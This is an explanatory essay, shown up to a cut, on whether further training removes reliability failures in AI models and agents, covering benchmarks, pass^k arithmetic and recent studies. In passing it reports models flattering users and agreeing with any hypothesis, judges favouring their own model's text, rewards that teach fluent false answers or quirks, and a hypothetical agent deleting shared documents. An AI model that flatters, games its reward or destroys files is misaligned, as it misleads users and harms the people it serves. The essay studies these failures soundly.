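# Whether Training Can Remove Reliability Failures in AI Systems

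## What reliability is and what it would mean to remove a failure

Reliability is how consistently an AI system does what it can do across repeated runs, small variations of a task, and changed conditions. Capability is a weaker property, which requires only that the system succeed at a task at least some of the time. Most of the systems in question are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as searching the web, editing files or changing a flight booking. These systems can now do mathematics and programming that most people can't, but they still sometimes get easy things wrong. One obvious response is to train them further, but researchers disagree about whether this removes a failure, makes it rarer, hides it or moves it somewhere else. They disagree partly about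 the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "reliable" and "fixed".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of things most people find easy. One task is to count the mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The right answer is four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is given this task ten times and answers "four" nine times and "five" once. The assistant plainly has the capability, and anyone who asked once would probably have been satisfied. But an employer who wants ten thousand such counts a day, with nobody checking, should expect about a thousand wrong ones and won't know which they are. If a job has ten steps of this difficulty and every step has to be right, the chance of finishing it correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

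Kelly and colleagues at Google call a model's best performance its capability "ceiling" and what it manages every time its reliability "floor". They found a gap between the two in all 18 models they tested. They also distinguish between a model that succeeds on most but not all attempts at a task and one that solves a task every time but fails a very similar one. For example, an assistant might always count the mugs without steam correctly but fail when asked to count the mugs with steam. Their benchmark therefore groups its prompts into families of four related items.

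### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before there were language models: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet carry over to AI agents, because each of its parts is hard to pin down. An agent can reach the correct result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and requests an agent will meet. The operating conditions drift as the surrounding software and data change. So in place of a single probability the Princeton researchers measure behaviour along four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. (They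 applied the measures to 15 models and found that two years of capability gains had brought only small gains in reliability.)

Consistency is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions. In one of their illustrations, an airline's customer-service agent receives the same refund request five times, with the same order and policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. They count the agent's steps and cost as well as the outcome, because an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on one run and 50,000 on another under the same conditions is hard to budget for, even if both runs end well.

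Robustness is stable performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter. An agent lacks it if it books the right flight to New York when a traveller asks for one "departing Friday morning" but gets the date wrong when a colleague asks for one "on Friday AM". An agent can also fail when a database starts returning its columns in a different order, or when a search tool times out and the agent takes the error message to mean that there were no results.

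Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance which outputs to trust. Part of it is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A software team might let an agent block code changes whenever it reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug, and learn a month later that its 90%-confident warnings were right 55% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that gives every warning 70% confidence, and is right about 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but does not help the team sort good warnings from bad. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". A model that can recognise its likely errors can abstain where it would otherwise hallucinate.

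Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly as bounded harm, meaning how bad the result is when an agent fails. For example, two file-management agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, but one puts a file in the wrong subfolder when it fails, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

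More of each quality is not always better. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be bad at its job. A consistent agent also need not be successful. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of success on a task, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score of 1.

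### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures of success over repeated attempts keep capability and reliability apart. Researchers who test code-writing models have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits their work: if automatic tests can check each program, a programmer can let the model try many times and keep whatever runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where the customer cannot discard the attempts that went wrong, and they introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. Write p for the chance of success on a single attempt at a given task. If attempts are independent, then

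pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate, pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

In practice p is unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures by running a task n times, counting the c successes, and considering every selection of k runs from the n. The share of selections that contain only successes estimates pass^k, and one minus the share that contain only failures estimates pass@k. For the mug question, with nine successes in ten runs and k = 4, there are 210 ways to select four runs, and 126 of them leave out the failed one, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. Raising the observed 0.9 to the fourth power gives 66%. That would be right if 0.9 were the true rate, but when the rate is estimated from a handful of runs,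 this shortcut gives too high a result on average, because overestimates of p raise the result more than equally large underestimates lower it.

Suppose Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while Model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average score alone does not distinguish these models. With four tries at each task and a way to recognise a correct answer, A solves practically everything, while B solves only what it solved before. If four successes in a row are required, B is far ahead. To calculate that result, each task's success rate has to be raised to the fourth power before averaging across tasks. Raising the overall 90% to the fourth power instead gives 66% for both models and hides the difference. On the Princeton consistency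 measure, A scores 0.64 and B scores 1, even though there are tasks B can never do.

Real models trade places in this way. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, worded each benchmark question in several equivalent ways and compared 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two percentage points. In 53% of the pairs, one model did better when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed. In the largest case, two small Llama models from 2024 had averages within 0.1 points of each other on a general-knowledge test, yet one led by 10.0 points on the all-five measure and trailed by 9.3 on the at-least-one measure. Most of the models compared are much weaker than today's best, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over, but models with similar averages can still rank differently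 on the two measures.

Published results often don't include enough data to do the calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies of agents for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. The formulas also assume that runs are independent, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats as something to check, because repeated runs can share a prompt template or a cached state. If a shared condition makes runs succeed or fail together, four successes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they would be if the runs were independent.

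### Random and systematic failures

Model A's failures are random, so they come and go when the same input is repeated, while Model B's are systematic and recur nearly every time on a particular input or kind of input. Rabanser and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between transient errors, which a retry can correct, and persistent errors, which reflect a blind spot.

Random failures come from the way language models generate text. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge at any word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it and still saw different outcomes,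 which they attributed to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

It takes repeated runs to see which kind of failure a model has. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty in a benchmark average into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance) / number of tasks

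where the run-to-run variance for a task is p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs. For model A the tasks are all alike, so the variance between tasks is zero and the run-to-run part is 0.09 divided by the number of runs. For model B the run-to-run part is zero and the variance between tasks is 0.09. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is three percentage points for both models, and nothing in the totals distinguishes them. With ten runs of each task, A's standard error falls to about one point. B's stays at three. What is uncertain about B is how it would do on tasks outside the sample, and running the same hundred tasks again says nothing about those. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

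The remedies may differ too. Model A already answers every question correctly most of the time, so it needs to do so more consistently. A majority vote over three independent attempts would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%, and over five attempts to about 99%. Training that reinforces the answers it already tends to get right might achieve the same without the extra attempts. None of this helps model B, which would get all three attempts wrong on the tasks it cannot do. B needs something it lacks, such as new examples, a more detailed view of images, a calculator, or a person to take over those tasks.

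For deployment, Rabanser and colleagues prefer a model that consistently fails on the same tasks, because a fixed and identifiable set of failing tasks allows targeted debugging and guardrails. That argument depends heavily on the operator being able to identify those tasks. An operator who knows that B cannot read faded receipts can easily work around the problem. If the operator does not know, B looks flawless to most users but fails completely for anyone whose work consists of faded receipts.

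Many real failures fall between A and B. A model may fail a question every time in one wording and pass it every time in another. This looks systematic to someone who repeats the same prompt, but random to someone who watches ordinary users. Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and five samples of each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations, two answers to different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For one small model, Qwen-3 8B, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. So measuring pass^k by repeating one prompt will tend to overestimate how well the model serves people who phrase things their own way.

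### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage rewards something slightly different from being right every time.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The objective is a good match to the text, which contains mistakes, disagreements and facts that appear only once.

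Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses the same way it earlier learned to predict text. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. It also teaches the model a style of answering, which can include a confident tone.

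In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from preferences, people or another model compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the scores. Training then encourages whatever the judges tend to like, and a fluent false answer can please a judge who does not check it. When the scores come from checkable answers, a program tests whether, for example, the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. It is much harder to raise these scores through style, but they are available only for tasks that a program can mark.

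Models A and B show why the stage matters. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, both models average 0.9, and an objective that counts only the average rates them equally. But they differ in what they can learn from those scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question and the procedure compares them. Model A produces a mixture of successes and failures on every question, so there are always successful attempts to strengthen. On the questions B cannot do, every attempt scores 0, so the comparison provides no training signal.

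A finished product combines the model with ordinary software that developers call the scaffold or harness. The harness supplies the tools, carries out the actions and determines whether to retry, check or stop. A failure that users see may therefore go away because someone changed the harness, even though the model did not change.

### Five levels of success

When a developer announces that a failure is fixed, the claim could mean several things, each of which requires different evidence. It helps to place these meanings on a scale.

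1. Someone has detected the failure and measured how often it happens.
2. The failure is rarer on the test that found it.
3. The failure is rarer on held-out variants, meaning cases of the same kind that the developers kept out of training.
4. The failure stays rare under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training, and it stays rare after the model goes through further training for other purposes.
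5. The cause of the failure is gone, or a guarantee bounds how often the failure can happen.

In the mug example, level 1 is the table of ten answers with one "five" in it. If the developers train on that photograph and the assistant then answers "four" a hundred times out of a hundred, they have reached level 2, but the assistant may have learned only that this picture goes with the word "four". Even when the score on a whole test improves, developers need to check the individual items. Faghih and colleagues found that switching on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 3 points on average, while a quarter of the questions became easier to get right across wordings and about a third became harder.

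Level 3 requires photographs of other mugs that were not used in training. Private test sets exist for this purpose. In Humanity's First Exam, 432 of the 544 prompts are private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Secrecy keeps the answers out of the training data. It protects less well against developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, because the private prompts then influence which version is kept, even if the developers never see them.

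At level 4, the model must still answer correctly when the mugs are in a dim café among candles and the question comes in Portuguese halfway through a long task, and so must next spring's version, retrained to write better code. A held-out test does not settle whether a model meets this standard, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. When Faghih and colleagues label a question "reliable", they mean only that the model succeeded on every wording they tried.

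Only Level 5 matches the ordinary meaning of "removed", and there are two different ways to reach it. One is to show that whatever in the model produced the wrong count is no longer there. This requires ruling out suppression, in which the failure no longer shows in tests but its cause remains in the model. Rabanser and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that developers could optimise for reliability scores without dealing with the underlying failures, and so create a false sense of security.

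The other way is a bound on the failure rate. Some bounds come from statistics, which requires a great many trials when the failure is rare. Aviation regulators use this kind of bound and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Other bounds come from the design of the system. If the refund software refuses any payment above $500 without a supervisor's approval, then no output of the model can cause an unapproved refund of $5,000. The system then reaches level 5 for that particular harm, though the model itself may still be at level 1. Guarantees are easiest to get for narrow tasks. A bound holds only under stated conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues say that nobody can yet state those conditions for a general-purpose agent.

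### The views to come

In *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether general methods will make agents better in every respect or whether each dimension of reliability will need painstaking work of its own. There are six different views on this question.

The most optimistic view is that today's failures will mostly fade as models become more capable. Some people attribute false answers to scoring, since a model that gets no credit for "I don't know" scores better by guessing. They expect better rewards to remove these errors. Others think developers can train consistency directly by rewarding a model for giving the same correct answer across runs and wordings. Sceptics reply that training often hides a failure or moves it elsewhere, so test results improve while the tendency remains. More pessimistic critics argue that some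 errors cannot be trained away even in principle, because they follow from how language models learn or from limits on what any such system can compute. A final group accepts that models will be imperfect and tries to make the system around them reliable, using checks, tools, permissions and people to catch errors before they do damage.

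## The view that reliability follows from general progress

On the most optimistic view, most of the failures researchers measure today are temporary and will fade as developers build better models, often without anyone working on the particular failure. Someone who holds this view can accept that current models are unreliable, because the claim is about future models.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts gives the view some support. If attempts are independent, a model's pass^k lies between pass@1 raised to the power k, as for Model A, and pass@1 itself, as for Model B. For a model that averages 90%, the chance of 16 successes in a row is therefore between 19% and 90%. At an average of 99% the range is 85% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is about 98% to 99.9%. So a model that becomes accurate enough also becomes reliable on the kind of task used to measure the average, even if nobody trains it for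 consistency.

Small gains can also matter a great deal in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without error 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) regards Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, as incremental improvements, yet he thinks they took coding agents from making frequent mistakes to being "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". This is one experienced user's impression of the models combined with their coding harnesses, and he gives no failure rates.

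Failures may also share causes. A model that learns to work through a problem in steps before answering could get better at counting letters, adding in unusual number bases and following multi-part instructions, even if its developers only meant to improve its mathematics.

Finally, people who hold this view can say that much of the published evidence against it is out of date. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study that found ethical problems with using AI for therapy but tested older models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) discusses an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on written questions. All of the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not object to the study's design, but he doubts that it supports sweeping conclusions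 about AI in 2026.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) is the most direct test of whether known failures fade. The two Stanford researchers chose 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave and repeated the original set-ups on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. They put the results online on 2 November 2026. The work is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report the journal Nature published that month.

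In 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent citations, although some models still do.

For each finding, they drew a trend line through the 20 models' results by release date and read off the size of the effect on 30 September 2026. They classified the finding as expired if this was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper. For example, a finding that models lose 40 percentage points of accuracy under some condition would count as expired once the trend line reached a loss of 8 points.

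| Verdict | Findings | What they mostly concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Counting letters, arithmetic in other bases, finding facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Questions that need two facts combined, instructions spread over several turns, social biases, invented names of software packages, errors in specialist fields |
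| Persists | 8 | Preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges that favour their own model's text, praise that follows the user's preference, random numbers that are not evenly spread |

Thirty-nine of the 50 effects had shrunk substantially or disappeared. According to UA.News, the traits that disappeared did so an average of about 16 months after the publication that described them. The times varied a lot. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about a month and a half after researchers reported it, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years. Queen and Zou estimated an expiry time only for the findings that expired, and the other 28 have no such date yet, so the average is not the time a typical flaw takes to go away.

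The retest supports the optimistic view more strongly for some failures than for others. The expired findings mostly describe things that models once could not do, which are the failures that general progress should remove. Many of the 50 findings are not reliability failures. A bias toward longer answers, for instance, can be perfectly consistent. The 44% of findings that expired is therefore not an estimate of the share of reliability failures that have gone away.

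A finding can also stop holding for the overall trend while the effect remains strong in some individual models, which matters to anyone using them. UA.News also relays a caution from Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University. He pointed out that scientific papers have contained more made-up references since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The number of invented references in print can therefore rise even if the newest models invent fewer per request.

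A failure can also disappear in the form that researchers first described but survive in a related form. Halluhard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of non-existent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of unsupported claims only from 83.9% to 29.5%. A test that checks only for non-existent sources would miss the larger remaining problem. Opus 4.5 is about a year old and current models may well do better on both counts, but there is no reason to assume that the two errors decline together.

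### Why a failure's disappearance does not reveal its cause

The retest was not designed to test the optimistic view's claim about causes. Between GPT-3.5 and the models of September 2026, developers changed the models' size, their training text, their rewards, and how long they reason before answering. Any of these changes could have removed a flaw. To find out which one did, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these ways, and almost nobody outside the large developers can afford that.

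A flaw may disappear because developers set out to fix it. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's safety report on its newest model as matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, in which everyday problems are increasingly under control because models are smarter and developers have got better at addressing known issues. Only the first reason fits the view that reliability follows from general progress. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, is much harsher about the second. He says companies use large numbers of people to cover up failures one at a time, without disclosing it, and new failures keep appearing. His example is ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, hours after news organisations had reported it. He says OpenAI had apparently patched the problem by the time he tried it himself a couple of hours later.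 He gives no figures, and he would have seen the same result if ChatGPT had started to find the morning's news articles without a patch.

Another possibility is that the models have learned the test questions. Queen and Zou used the published set-ups, and some of these questions had become famous, so later training data probably contained many discussions of them. Developers try to remove test questions from training text by searching for matching strings of words, but this misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls these reworded copies semantic duplicates and reports finding them in the training text of Olmo 3, an open model, for 76% of one set of programming problems and for all of another. According to the paper's abstract, training on semantic duplicates in controlled experiments raised benchmark scores by up to 22 percentage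 points. This does not show that duplicates explain any of the 22 expired findings, but an effect of that size could account for a good part of a decline.

How quickly a flaw disappears gives a little evidence about why it disappeared. A developer needs months to train and release a model, so if a flaw disappears six weeks after a paper describes it, the paper probably wasn't the reason. But the developer may have already noticed the flaw and been working on it. Models that took too long over simple sums cost more money to run, so developers had their own reasons to fix that flaw.

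Progress can also bring systematic faults that earlier models did not have, and retesting old findings cannot detect them. A fairly harmless example appeared after the release of GPT-5.1, when OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* reports that OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

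### Agents that became more accurate but only slightly more reliable

An older argument is that progress makes reliability worse. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made it in their Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They found that later models gave more correct answers than earlier ones, but also gave confident wrong answers where the earlier ones had avoided the question. They also needed human ratings of difficulty to find out whether models are safe on tasks that people find easy. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes their question set, in which 189 people in the United States and Britain supplied the ratings and each question has 27 different wordings. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the worry remains that models can become more accurate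 without becoming more dependable.

The Princeton study is the main recent evidence for that worry. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that an earlier audit had found to contain errors.

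Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then gave it five paraphrases of the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data that the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They calculated twelve metrics from the results: four for consistency, three each for robustness and predictability, and two for safety.

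Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even among the latest models. The researchers suggest one explanation, which is that the customer service tasks in τ-bench follow a fixed structure, whereas the open-ended research tasks in GAIA can go wrong in more ways.

The individual metrics moved very differently:

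- Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did especially well on it. The most recent models also broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often.
- The ability to tell good answers from bad ones generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order.
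- Robustness to broken tools and changed data formats was already close to its maximum for most models. Robustness to reworded instructions varied widely and showed only modest gains in the latest models.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them, while nobody optimised for consistency in the same way. If they are right, this counts against the optimistic view, because the dimensions that improved would be the ones developers worked on. But they infer this from the pattern of results, without information about what each developer did.

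Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task and so vary more between runs. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than other models, though here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

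The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a conclusion about AI agents in general. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might have produced different results. Most models scored near the top of the scale for robustness to faults from the start, so those scores could hardly have risen. That lowers the trend in overall reliability for a reason unrelated to the models' dependability.

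In a simpler experiment at Washington State University, reliability improved slightly faster than accuracy. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes how Mesut Cicek and his colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked it ten times, in identical words, whether the research had supported each one. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right all ten times rose from 66.3% to 72.9%. Both models are small and now old, and the gains were modest on both measures.

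The errors in that experiment were far from random. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt would get all ten attempts right for only 11% of hypotheses. GPT-5 mini did so for 73%. Most of its errors came from a strong tendency to agree with whatever hypothesis it received. A year of general progress barely reduced this failure. When the research had not supported a hypothesis, ChatGPT recognised this only 16.4% of the time, up from 13.6% the year before.

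### Easy questions when every attempt counts

Humanity's First Exam is a more demanding test of consistency on easier material. Kelly and colleagues started with failures of leading models that were widely shared on social media, sorted them into narrow skills, and wrote new prompts for each skill. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 kinds of task, such as basic arithmetic, following format rules, and perceiving colours and objects. Each model attempted every prompt four times, making 16 attempts per family.

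The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and they scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When all 16 attempts in a family had to succeed, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. So even the best model made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen.

That is much better than would be expected from the single-attempt accuracy if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt. In that case, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts right with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The five leaders did so in 86% of families, which means that their errors cluster on particular prompts. With 544 prompts and four attempts each, an error rate of 3% gives about 65 errors in 2,176 attempts. These errors fall in the 14% of families that were not perfect, or about 19 families, and average more than three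 per family. Independent errors would have been spread over about 52 families, with little more than one in each.

Errors in perceiving images account for 73% of the wrong answers on the benchmark, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

The researchers chose prompts on which models had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A seed prompt qualified for the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that the failure would look absurd. The five models included the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The leading models would presumably score above 97% on a random sample of easy questions. The researchers selected the prompts in May and June 2026 and the paper is dated 24 November, so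 newer models may have scored well partly because they came later than the ones that had failed. But some models may have answered many of the prompts correctly from the start, since a single error by the weakest of the five was enough to qualify a prompt.

The comparison between models is the best evidence for the optimistic view. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% on the lenient measure and from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict one. Models that seemed almost equally capable on easy tasks therefore differed greatly in how reliably they did them, and the gap between the two scores was much smaller for the better models. Not all of this difference reflects progress over time, because the comparison includes small, fast models that developers sell alongside their best ones.

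### How long a task can be at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of task an agent can complete. It finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. The gap between the two shows how much shorter tasks must be for the model's chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%.

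The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of this trade-off. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If λ is this failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is

p(t) = e^(−λt)

which falls by half over every equal stretch of time, like the amount of a radioactive substance. To find the length at which success has probability q, set p(t) = q and solve for t, which gives t = −ln q / λ. The unknown rate λ cancels when one horizon is divided by the other:

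80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

So an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about 52 seconds, or one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon.

In this model, reliability follows from general progress even if nobody works on it specifically, because anything that lengthens the 50% horizon lengthens the 80% and 99% horizons by the same factor. Each doubling of the 50% horizon replaces the success rate on a task of fixed length with its square root, so four doublings raise success on a one-hour task from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%.

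METR's figures for two models do not fit the constant rate:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 09 min |

Both models have shorter 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizons, which means they fail more of the shorter tasks than expected. This could happen if each model always fails some tasks, whatever their length. Suppose that Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks and had a constant failure rate on the others. It would then succeed on only 84% of even the shortest tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 0.09 times its 50% horizon, as METR found. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives at least 10% of tasks that it could never do. Other explanations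 would also fit, such as failure rates that vary between tasks without reaching 100%. In any of these cases, the shortfall comes from differences between tasks, so making the agent a little more careful in every minute would not remove it.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizon given for Mythos Preview is a lower bound and the ratio is an upper bound. METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. The rise in the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to over three hours therefore spans two versions of the test, though the revision is unlikely to explain most of a nearly sevenfold increase. Because the estimate of Mythos Preview's 50% horizon has no upper bound, these numbers cannot show whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is closing.

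An 80% horizon is also an average over tasks, so it does not distinguish random failures from systematic ones.

### Where the measures conflict and where only their definitions do

These studies disagree partly because they count different things as reliability. For example, a hypothetical agent's success rate on each task might rise from 20% to 80%, while rewording the instructions still reduces its successes by a tenth, as it did before.

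| Measure | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 20% | 80% |
| Four successes in a row (pass^4) | 0.2% | 41% |
| Princeton outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Princeton robustness to rewording | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When an agent's success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its chance of doing the work four times without a mistake rises from almost nothing to 41%, but its scores on the Princeton measures don't change. Outcome consistency is as high for regular failure as for regular success, and it drops to zero at a success rate of 50%. An agent that improves steadily will therefore appear less and less consistent until it reaches 50%. Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, so it does not rise when both double.

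Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed the metrics to separate reliability from accuracy. The metrics are useful for finding out whether developers are making agents dependable in ways that accuracy scores would miss. They are less useful to an employer deciding whether this year's agent can do a job that last year's could not. Pass^k on similar work would be a better guide for that decision. Some of the contrast between rapid capability gains and flat reliability therefore results from how the metrics define reliability. These definitions may also partly explain the finding that small models are often more consistent, because a weak model fails the same hard tasks every time.

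Other results do not depend on these definitions. Models do not automatically get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as they succeed more often, and on GAIA they did not get better at it over two years. Queen and Zou also found that a model gave more praise than its predecessors to whatever its user preferred, which the arithmetic of consistency does not explain.

On the measures that count successes directly, stronger models are more reliable. They get more families of easy questions entirely right, and they complete longer tasks at an 80% success rate. In both cases, and in the Washington State experiment, failures are more concentrated on particular tasks than they would be if errors were independent. The Princeton agents are a partial exception, since they often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another under identical conditions. They used tools over many steps,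 and one different choice early in such a task can change everything that follows, whereas the other two research groups that repeated their prompts asked for a single answer.

The optimistic view is most plausible for failures that reflect something a model could not yet do, such as counting letters or keeping track of a long text. It is much less persuasive for flattery and self-preference. Greater capability would not obviously reduce flattery, and if the people or models scoring the answers give flattering ones higher scores, further training may make a model better at flattering.

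## The view that better rewards can remove false answers

Some researchers think that scoring encourages false answers, much as it encourages flattery, and that better scoring would make false answers much rarer. On this view, a model that gives a false answer could often have abstained, but its training didn't reward it for doing so.

### Why guessing gets a better score

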